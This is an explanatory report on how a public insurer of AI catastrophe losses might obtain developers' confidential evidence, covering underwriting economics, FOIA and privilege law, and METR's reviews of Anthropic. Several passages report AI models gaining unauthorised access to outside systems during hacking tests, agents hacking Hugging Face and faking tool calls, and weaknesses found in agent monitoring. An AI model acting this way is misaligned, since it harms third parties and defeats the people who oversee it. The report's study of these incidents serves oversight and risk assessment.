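# Sharing AI Developers' Confidential Information with a Public Insurer: The Legal Rules

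## Why a public insurer of AI losses would need developers' secrets

A public insurer of AI losses would be a government body that promises to pay part of the cost when an AI system causes more damage than its developer or private insurers can cover. It would have to judge how likely each developer is to cause a disaster. Developers hold much of the evidence for this in their test results, security reviews and records of near misses. No such insurer appears to exist yet, so models for sharing this information have to come from older fields, chiefly American bank supervision, nuclear licensing and freedom-of-information law.

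### Insurance, reinsurance and the backstop

Underwriting means deciding which risks to insure, at what price and on what conditions. An insurer with more risk than it wants to hold can buy reinsurance, which means paying another insurer to take some of that risk. A government can insure an AI developer directly or reinsure the private companies that do.

A public insurer faces two old problems. The first is adverse selection. Suppose one developer guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) in a sealed facility, while another keeps them on ordinary servers. An insurer that cannot tell the two apart has to charge both the same. The careful developer finds the price too high and leaves, so the insurer is left with the careless one, which pays too little for its risk. The second problem, moral hazard, arises after the policy starts, because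 a developer that no longer bears the full cost of a theft has less reason to prevent one.

Compulsory insurance deals with adverse selection because developers cannot opt out, but it does nothing about moral hazard. To reduce moral hazard, the insurer must either leave part of the loss with the developer or find out what the developer is doing and set premiums accordingly. Leaving part of the loss with the developer is a weak remedy for extreme losses, because a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway has nothing more to lose. For those losses, the insurer therefore needs information about what the developer is doing.

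A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what developers and private insurers can bear. The United States has had one for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers: private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backstops losses above that. Britain created a backstop for terrorism losses, Pool Re, in 1993, and Congress created one through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in 2002.

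The case for treating AI the same way rests mostly on correlated losses. Ordinary insurance works because few policyholders have losses at the same time. Gregory Allen points out in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that one defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies at once. The private market is also small relative to the possible losses. OpenAI had reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Trout and colleagues expect private capital to cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and consider scenarios above about $50 billion nearly uninsurable without the state.

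As of early December 2026, no government appears to run a backstop for such losses. In September, CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare one. The Trump administration has relied on liability law instead, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found legal experts unsure whether developers or their customers would have to pay. China comes closest to a backstop. Guidelines issued by four of its agencies in March 2026 call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI, but the scheme is still a pilot and is meant to speed adoption. The terrorism programmes might cover some AI losses. TRIA applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, and an attack carried out with AI could presumably qualify.

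Taxpayers may have to cover AI losses even without a public insurance programme. Governments tend to rescue industries they consider vital, and companies that expect rescue take less care, an effect economists call charity hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* gives two conditions for it to arise in AI: a catastrophe big enough to force an emergency response, and an industry important enough for the government to bail out. If both hold, the public in effect already insures frontier developers for free.

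### What each proposal assumes the insurer can see

A public insurer needs almost no secrets from developers if it does not try to price risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the American government set its nuclear indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Anyone could check the fee, but it gave operators no reason to reduce risk except by building a smaller plant. The government needs confidential evidence once it wants its terms to reflect how well a company manages danger.

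The CSIS backstop copies the layered structure of the Price-Anderson Act. Developers and their insurers would pay the first losses, an industry pool would pay the next, and the federal government would pay losses above that. CSIS takes rough sizes for the first two layers from the industry report by Trout and colleagues, with $500 million for the first and low tens of billions of dollars for the second. The statute would define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies it.

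CSIS relies on two channels for information and does not expect the government to inspect developers itself. The first is a national incident database, where reporting would be voluntary and anonymous for routine failures and compulsory for severe ones. The second is a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess developers under a government licence. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, paid for the CSIS report, which is a reason to read CSIS's enthusiasm for IVOs with some care.

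CSIS also argues that AI incident data is mostly less sensitive than cybersecurity data, because a report that a system invented a medical billing code doesn't help attackers. That seems right for everyday failures but is much less convincing for the events a backstop exists to cover. A full account of how somebody copied a model's weights, or how a model got out of a sealed test environment, could well help future attackers.

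Trout and colleagues want the insurer to see much more. The paper's 37 authors include staff of insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, and the lead author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance. They describe eight parts of a working market, from pooled incident data to claims handling, with a government backstop for losses no private insurer can carry. Underwriters would ask about safeguards, human oversight, test logs and the people in charge of risk, then supplement the answers with repeated technical tests and, later, usage data from model providers. Trout and colleagues expect this market for everyday AI products to serve as a trial for insuring the developers themselves.

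They think some disclosure has to be compulsory, because no amount of persuasion is likely to make developers report near misses that could hurt their reputations. They also see limits to what an insurer can obtain. After an accident, investigators might learn most by examining a model's internal workings, but that requires deep access to the model and raises trade-secret and security problems for its owner. Governments could also give private insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

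Trout's 2024 scheme instead tries to price risk without collecting developers' secrets. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reserves government schemes of this sort for strictly uninsurable risks. Every developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would assign a cost to various disasters and estimate their probabilities by regularly surveying independent experts and the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

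Under that method, each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted, for example if 30 per cent choose a figure that the group expected only 20 per cent to choose. A respondent who believes that enough others are answering honestly does best, on average, by doing the same. Developers could then reveal what their private knowledge implies about risk without handing over the knowledge itself.

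A developer that pays the fee still has a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests raising the rewards dramatically or leaving out a developer's own answer when the agency calculates that developer's fee, and making sure that independent experts form the vast majority of respondents. The second remedy would defeat much of the survey's purpose, because it excludes the respondent that knows most about the developer's security. The independent experts may never have seen the confidential evidence. The survey could also repeat the nuclear mistake, because its sample question is about how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that question alone would reward smaller training runs and little else. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

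A government could not rely on private insurers' premiums to measure the risk of the worst AI losses, even if those insurers inspected developers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, favours compulsory private liability insurance, with higher prices for developers whose systems are hard to evaluate, but explains that once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer loses no more if it is larger still. Competition therefore gives insurers no reason to price losses beyond that point correctly. A public underwriter (the government body that decides whether, and at what price, to provide cover) would be taking on those losses, so it needs its own assessment of them.

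### How serious the information gap is

CSIS regards information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows far more than the insurer, as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It starts from nine criteria for an insurable risk that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI and found that it failed three outright, including those on information asymmetry and the maximum possible loss. CSIS puts asymmetry first because insurers that cannot verify what customers do cannot price adverse selection or moral hazard. It argues that every other failure becomes easier to fix once insurers can verify what customers do.

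The evidence is decent, though much of it concerns companies that use AI rather than build it. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, most answers rested on opinion because underwriters collected little data on AI use. A finding from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re bears more directly on developers. It concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases of the strongest models had left insurers unable to evaluate those models.

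Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that existing liability policies already cover many AI losses without mentioning them, and that policies written expressly for AI will grow as cyber insurance did. They put the American cyber market at $16.6 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $16 billion that Trout and colleagues give for cyber premiums worldwide. Trout and colleagues add that insurance covers only 1 to 10 per cent of total cyber losses. Abraham and Sharkey's basic prediction may well still hold for ordinary claims, and a few insurers have begun selling AI policies without government help.

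A growing market in $50 million policies would not show that anyone can carry a loss as extreme as $100 billion. CSIS replies that its backstop would never trigger if the optimists are right, "and thus would cost nothing". But a backstop can change behaviour even if it never pays out, and CSIS itself cites evidence that TRIA has generated moral hazard.

Nuclear insurance offers some reason to think that access to a company's operations helps insurers estimate risk. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers put serious reactor incidents at roughly one in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that estimate to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had put them at one in 20,000, which was far too low. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers' on-site inspections and dedicated engineering staff. This is thin evidence, since it comes from a single industry.

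### The legal terms

The information a developer would hand over falls into several legal categories, and a single file may belong to more than one. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A method of training a model is a likely example. Confidential commercial information is business information that its owner keeps private, whether or not it is a trade secret. A developer's list of customers affected by a failure might qualify.

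Privilege is a right to withhold certain communications, above all those between a client and a lawyer, from an opponent in court. Showing a privileged document to an outsider, even a government agency, generally ends the protection against everyone else unless a statute, called a non-waiver rule, preserves it. This matters because the most useful document for an underwriter may be the report of an accident investigation, and companies often run those investigations through their lawyers. Trout and colleagues report that, in cyber insurance, firms have buried forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

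The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone a right to the records of federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. It does not cover a private insurer's files. A developer can rely on a contract to keep its test results confidential when it shows them to a private underwriter, but once it gives the same results to a federal agency, any journalist, competitor or plaintiff's lawyer may request them. The most relevant exemptions, each with its own tests, are Exemption 3 (records that another statute protects), Exemption 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information) and Exemption 8 (records on the supervision of financial institutions).

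### Candour against public scrutiny

Developers will disclose less if they expect disclosure to hurt them. On 9 October 2026, the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate delay. It changed direction within five weeks. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed official, that on 12 November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because the threat of enforcement could discourage companies from sharing information. That advice concerned punishment, but publicity can hurt developers too, since a published incident report can lead to a lawsuit just as a regulator's finding can.

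In aviation, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has eased the same fear by removing identifying details from reports and giving those who file them limited protection from enforcement. It receives tens of thousands of reports a year. CSIS wants similar protections for AI incidents and, for severe ones, a statute that shields reports from FOIA requests and lawsuits. Anonymous reports can show how often a kind of failure happens, but a public underwriter would still need files that identify the developer to decide whether to cover it.

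Secrecy also creates a problem when the money is public. If a public insurer charges too little, the loss falls on taxpayers, perhaps decades later, rather than on owners who put up the capital, as it would with a private insurer. In the meantime, outsiders cannot tell whether the fee is fair or a subsidy to a favoured industry. Weil would require private insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. The argument for openness is at least as strong for a public insurer, but an assessment detailed enough for outsiders to check would have to include some of the test results and security findings that developers most want to protect.

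## Deciding what information the underwriter needs

A public underwriter has reason to ask for confidential information only if the answer could change whether it offers cover, what it charges or what conditions it sets. This excludes much of the technical detail that an engineer would find interesting. The underwriter still needs a lot of information, because a small error in estimating a developer's risk is expensive when the possible loss runs to billions of dollars.

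### The price of not knowing

No government sells such cover, so this example is hypothetical. Two developers each want insurance against a $20 billion loss. In any year, the careful developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing that loss, and the careless one has a 0.9 per cent chance. Before expenses and profit, a fair premium is the probability multiplied by the loss, which is $20 million for the careful developer and $180 million for the careless one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each of them the average, $100 million.

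While both developers buy cover, the insurer collects $200 million a year and expects to pay out the same amount. But the careful developer is paying $100 million a year for cover that costs $20 million to provide, and it will leave unless it has some reason to overpay. The insurer then collects $100 million from the careless developer against an expected cost of $180 million. It can stop the losses by raising the premium to $180 million, but the careful developer stays uninsured. If that developer later causes a $20 billion disaster and cannot pay, victims or taxpayers still bear the loss.

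The insurer would be slow to discover the mistake from claims. An event with a 0.9 per cent annual chance happens about once in 111 years, so the insurer has roughly an 83 per cent chance of seeing no claim in its first 20 years. It therefore can't rely on past claims to learn which developers are dangerous, as a motor insurer can with drivers, and has to find out in advance.

Compulsory cover would keep both developers insured, each at a premium of $100 million, but the moral hazard would remain. If the careless developer became as safe as its rival, expected losses would fall by $160 million a year, but an insurer that could not see the improvement would still charge it $100 million.

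Imperfect evidence still helps. Suppose half of all applicants are careful, and a review grades each applicant correctly four times out of five. The fair premium is then $52 million for a developer with a good grade and $148 million for one with a bad grade. A careful developer with the right grade pays about half the pooled price, but one careful developer in five gets the wrong grade and pays more than seven times the true cost of its coverage. If the review is right 19 times out of 20, the premiums become $28 million and $172 million, and only one careful developer in 20 gets the wrong grade. On these figures, better evidence can be worth tens of millions of dollars a year on a single policy.

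### The four underwriting questions

The example assumed that the size and probability of the loss were known. A real underwriter has to estimate how likely a severe loss is and how large it could be. It also needs to know how good a developer's controls are and whether losses would hit many insured companies at once. Controls affect both the likelihood and the size of a loss, but they are worth studying separately because a developer can improve them during the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists ways insurers can use this information, including pricing each policyholder individually and refusing cover unless the policyholder follows particular safety practices.

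The size of a loss depends largely on facts outside the developer, such as how many hospitals run on its model and how long they could manage without it. The US Treasury already estimates such losses from terrorism without collecting anyone's technical secrets. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe its annual "data call", in which officials write a detailed account of an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers must answer. A contractor combines their answers and removes their names before the Treasury sees the results. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

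Carpenter and his co-authors want a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so the idea is cheap to try. They concede that an AI catastrophe might be global or set off others, which would make it much harder to describe than a bomb in one city. The exercise also estimates the cost of each scenario but not its probability, so the underwriter would learn that a given failure costs $20 billion but not which developer is nine times more likely to cause it.

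Correlation between losses matters even when it does not change the average cost. If the two developers in the example fail independently, the chance that both cause a $20 billion loss in the same year is about one in 111,000. If a single event, such as an attack on a shared supplier, could cause both losses, the chance could be as high as one in 1,000. Expected losses are still $200 million a year, but the government must now be ready to pay $40 billion at once.

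The public may never have heard of the shared supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. If a contractor like that worked for several developers, one mistake could produce incidents at all of them. No developer can see this shared risk from its own files, so the underwriter has to compare the files of every company it insures. To do that, it needs the same facts from each company in the same format.

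### A schedule of information

Auditors also have to choose what to see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts the evidence into four types (structural, procedural, operational and technical) and discusses the minimum access an auditor needs to each. Structural information, which includes a company's governance arrangements, is the easiest to share. Much of it is public or nearly so, and leaking the rest could embarrass the company but would be of little use to a thief. But wider access to model weights or training systems could lead to catastrophic misuse.

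*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor's access to information should depend on the audit's purpose and how much confidence it must provide. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more unpublished information and examines the whole company as well as its models. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the top two levels.

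The illustrative schedule below applies the same reasoning to a public underwriter. It uses four kinds of access, from least to most intrusive: a signed summary, the unredacted document, interviews with staff, and supervised tests. In a supervised test, the underwriter's experts choose what to test, and the developer's staff run the test on the developer's own machines while the experts watch.

| Item | Question it helps answer | Sensitivity | Least intrusive access that suffices |
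|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: past totals and plans for the policy year | Likelihood | Medium; plans help rivals | Summary, with invoices for a sample |
| Data sources | Likelihood; correlation, if developers share datasets | Medium to high | Summary by category; full document only for hazardous material |
| Training methods | Likelihood | Very high | Summary of the steps that the safety case relies on, then interviews |
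| Internal evaluations | Likelihood; controls | Medium; very high for weapons and hacking tests | Unredacted results, including failures; supervised repeat of a sample |
| Security of model weights | Controls; likelihood of theft | Very high; flaws help attackers | Unredacted security reviews, read on site; supervised tests |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Controls | High | Unredacted error rates and missed cases; supervised tests |
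| Internal deployment | Likelihood; controls | High | Unredacted list of uses and permissions; interviews |
| Incidents and near misses | All four | High until the developer fixes the flaw | Unredacted records; raw logs for severe cases |
| Customers by sector, and power to shut a model off | Severity; correlation | Medium | Summary |
| Shared suppliers and software | Correlation | Medium | Summary in a common format |

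Computing power is the easiest training detail to check, but it is a poor measure of danger by itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports its central finding that progress on well-specified tasks was running at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. An underwriter that tracked only computing power would have missed the acceleration.

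The data row needs less detail than the sensitivity of training data might suggest. An underwriter needs to know, for example, whether the developer trained a model on material about dangerous pathogens, and whether several developers used a dataset that an attacker could have tampered with. It does not need a full list of the websites and books used.

Internal deployment is the developer's own use of its models, often before release and with wide access to company systems. It is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both released and unreleased models. It argues that some kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside Anthropic than through outside use. If Anthropic is right, an underwriter that examined only products on sale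 would miss the larger part of that risk. The report also covers monitoring, weight security and the limits of both, so an underwriter could begin by asking for the unredacted version.

Supervised tests of a developer's monitoring can reveal weaknesses that its documents omit. Bot Mutiny reports that during a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A written description of the system would probably have listed its features correctly but omitted the vulnerabilities, because OpenAI did not know about them.

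The underwriter needs current information as much as detailed information. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. They propose stating the assumptions behind each finding and letting the finding lapse when an assumption fails. For slow-moving matters such as governance, they propose periodic reviews, with extra ones after a new release or a serious incident. An annual insurance policy needs similar provisions. If the careful developer's annual chance of a loss tripled halfway through the year, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the fair premium for that year would be $40 million instead of $20 million.

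### What unpublished evidence changed for METR

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of whether confidential evidence changes an expert's assessment. The reviewers read fuller versions of published reports, so their findings show roughly what an underwriter would miss by reading only the public versions.

The clearest case concerns monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

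The reviewers could read some examples that were left out of the public version of the report. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

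The withheld examples changed the reasons for the conclusion more than the conclusion itself, and an insurer should care about the reasons. A discount for good monitoring makes sense if a developer is safe because its monitoring works, and the premium might then hold steady for a while. But if the developer is safe because its models are still limited, the discount is a mistake and the premium should rise as the models improve. An underwriter with only the public report might have set a reasonable premium for 2026 and one that was much too low for 2027.

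An earlier review shows why the underwriter also needs evidence the developer did not produce. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of people using the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field.

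Public wording can also hide how close a developer is to a limit. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but an insurer whose policy terms changed at a factor of two would have wanted the number.

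METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for that risk.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise on misaligned agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk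 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An underwriter may be able to rely on published reviews for some questions, but probably not for how fast a developer's models are improving.

### What an incident record has to contain

Near misses are valuable to an underwriter because there are too few disasters to estimate risk from. A near miss shows which control failed and what stopped the damage. But a count of incidents alone can overstate or understate the risk, as several records from 2026 show.

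In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on hacking tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, or 21 per cent. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it puts on general-release models such as Fable 5. The rate therefore describes the model's tendencies without its usual controls and is not a forecast for the released product. To price a policy on that product, an underwriter would also need to know how often the controls work.

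The four cases involving Anthropic's outside testing partner show the opposite problem, a first count that was too low. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 test transcripts, the logs of what a model did, and found three incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only after it assembled transcripts to share with METR in August and noticed a set that its search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

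Preparing evidence for an outsider made the developer examine its own records more closely, so access can help even if the outsider finds nothing. The episode also shows that an incident record should state how many transcripts the developer searched and how. Even with those details, "four in 481 million" would be meaningless as an accident rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and included many tests unrelated to hacking.

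OpenAI's experience shows how much the raw logs can add. Its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an outside investigation by researchers from Redwood Research and METR, who estimated that about 700 agents took part. The investigators studied roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and 1.2 million other stored entries, and found that agents had successfully faked calls to software tools in at least 96 of the transcripts. Some of their major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. An underwriter who read only a one-page incident report would have learned that an attack had happened, but little about how hundreds of agents came to act together.

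A usable incident record needs to include when the event happened and when it was discovered, the model and its permissions, the safeguards in force, the harm done, and the number of comparable runs without problems. The developer's own summary is enough for routine cases, but in severe cases the underwriter's reviewers should be able to see the logs and make further requests.

### Model weights and training recipes

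An underwriter should almost never need a copy of a model's weights, because nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster by inspecting them. The underwriter needs to know how the model behaves, which supervised tests can assess, and how well the developer guards it, which a security review can assess. The developer can also provide a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, so that the underwriter can check that the model its experts tested is the one in use.

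Holding a second copy would also add to the risk that the underwriter insures. For example, if it raised the annual chance of a theft causing a $20 billion loss by 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would rise by $2 million a year.

Some questions require examining the model's internals, which Brundage and colleagues include among the things an auditor may need. Experts can do this without a copy of the model by running their analyses on the developer's machines and taking away only the results.

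A training recipe is the full set of instructions for producing a model, and an underwriter needs much less than that.

The underwriter needs to know which training steps the developer's safety argument depends on, and whether any have changed since the last review. In its August report, for example, Anthropic argues that the processes it used were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment. Nobody can judge that argument without knowing something about those processes. A written account of the relevant steps, followed by interviews with the people who ran them, should usually be enough, and neither would give anyone enough information to rebuild the model.

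The redactions in METR's November assessment complicate this. They included estimates of algorithmic progress, which are measurements rather than instructions but could still show a rival where to direct its research. The estimates were also among the most informative evidence about how quickly the models were improving. An underwriter that wants to price for that speed may have to let a few reviewers see the estimates and report back only a range and a note of what they saw. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share directly. However, the AI agents used for analysis in the Hugging Face investigation repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on such summaries.

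### The case against wide access

Deep reviews take a lot of skilled labour. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace involved about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. It covered one question about one company, and METR still would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 rather than its estimate of two. Such a review costs very little compared with the $80 million pricing error in the example. The shortage of people who can do the work is a bigger constraint, particularly for a government agency that would need several such reviews every year.

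False confidence is the stronger objection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the access Anthropic chooses to allow. Some of the evidence supports this. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic's pace had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the same assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

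Gyges's objection applies more to relying on a reviewer that the developer can shut out than to access itself. A public underwriter could refuse cover if a developer stopped allowing a check, and it might have legal power to demand the information. It would still have to look into its reviewers' possible conflicts of interest. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board and co-founded a company that helps insurers price AI risk.

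Even with better access, turning evidence into a probability would be difficult. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, calls sophisticated risk modelling for frontier systems the critical missing component. Their company sells such models, but the gap is real. A reviewer might read every document in the schedule and still be unable to say whether a developer's annual risk is 0.1 or 0.9 per cent. An underwriter that treats extensive documentation as proof of low risk could do worse than one that knows its estimate is a guess.

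The underwriter could limit both its demands for information and the false confidence by starting from the high price. In the illustrative case, it would quote every developer $180 million and reduce the premium only for evidence that its experts could test. The careful developer could then save up to $160 million a year by proving that it is careful, and could decide for itself which secrets were worth showing. This works only if developers must buy cover, because otherwise the careful one may leave. It also favours developers that are good at producing evidence, who may not be the safest.

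Every file the underwriter holds also adds to what a breach could expose. METR (2026) sorts its own confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A public underwriter would need precautions at least as strict, including secure places to review documents, because it would hold information about the security weaknesses of several competing developers. A single breach could expose all these weaknesses and cause the kind of correlated loss that is hardest to insure. For the most sensitive rows of the schedule, it is safer to leave the documents with the developer and keep only a dated note of what the reviewers saw and concluded.

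## Obtaining the information by consent, contract or compulsion

A public insurer could ask developers to volunteer evidence, require it as a condition of cover, or rely on a statute that obliges them to supply it whether or not they want cover. The table compares these three routes for a hypothetical federal insurer.

| | Voluntary submission | Condition of cover | Statutory duty |
|---|---|---|---|
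| Speed | Weeks, once both sides agree terms | Weeks to months, then again at each renewal | Often years to pass a law and write rules, then days for each incident |
| Completeness | Whatever the developer offers | Whatever the insurer asks, but only from applicants | Every developer the law covers, but only the facts it defines |
| Remedy for a missing answer | None | Refusal of cover, or a higher price | Fines and court orders |
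| Remedy for a false answer | Prosecution, if deliberate | Prosecution, back premiums, perhaps loss of cover | Prosecution and fines |
| Later confidentiality | General FOIA exemptions, helped by a promise of secrecy | The same, plus contractual limits on the insurer | Whatever protection Congress writes into the law |

Consent is usually the quickest way to get the information. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, and by early December they had agreed to hire outside auditors before the end of the year. But even a voluntary questionnaire can take months, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to give two rounds of public notice and then get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies. There may be fewer than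 ten frontier developers, but under the budget office's rules, a survey of most of an industry is presumed to meet the threshold.

A developer can withdraw its consent, as Anthropic did when it dropped a planned check midway through METR's assessment. An insurer can refuse cover or charge its highest price until it gets the information, but this works only on developers that want cover. A developer with something to hide may prefer to go uninsured, especially if it expects the government to rescue it anyway.

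A statutory duty also applies to that developer, but companies tend to report only what the statute defines, so a near miss just outside the definition often goes unreported. An insurer can change its questions at every renewal, while Congress may take years to amend a definition.

Lying to a federal agency is a crime whether a developer provides information by consent, under contract or under compulsion. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to an agency faces up to five years in prison. The same section covers concealment, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact. A contract or statute can create that duty, but a developer that volunteers information usually has none.

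How the insurer obtains information can also affect whether it stays confidential. For decades, the federal appeals court in Washington protected business information more readily when companies had volunteered it than when the government had demanded it. The Supreme Court removed much of the basis for that distinction in 2019. An agency's promise of secrecy still helps a company argue that its information should be withheld, but no contract can override FOIA, and only Congress can guarantee that a whole class of records will stay closed. Compulsion also creates a legal risk, because a company may argue that the government has taken its property if officials later reveal a secret they forced it to hand over.

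### The duty to disclose, and who suffers when cover is void

Insurance law requires applicants to disclose facts that bear on the risk because they know the risk better than the insurer does. Lord Mansfield gave the classic statement of this duty in *Carter v Boehm* (1766), a dispute over insurance on a British fort in Sumatra that the French had captured. He reasoned that an applicant who withholds such a fact misleads the insurer, and the policy is void. The insurer still lost the case, partly because it could have found out for itself how exposed the fort was.

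Broadly, a fact is material if it would have influenced a sensible insurer's decision to offer cover or the price it charged. American states differ on the rules. A California insurer can rescind a policy, cancelling it as though it had never existed, even if the applicant concealed a fact unintentionally. In New York a misstatement is material only if the truth would have led the insurer to refuse that contract. Most states expect ordinary applicants to answer the insurer's questions honestly, and silence about something the insurer never asked about voids cover only if it was fraudulent.

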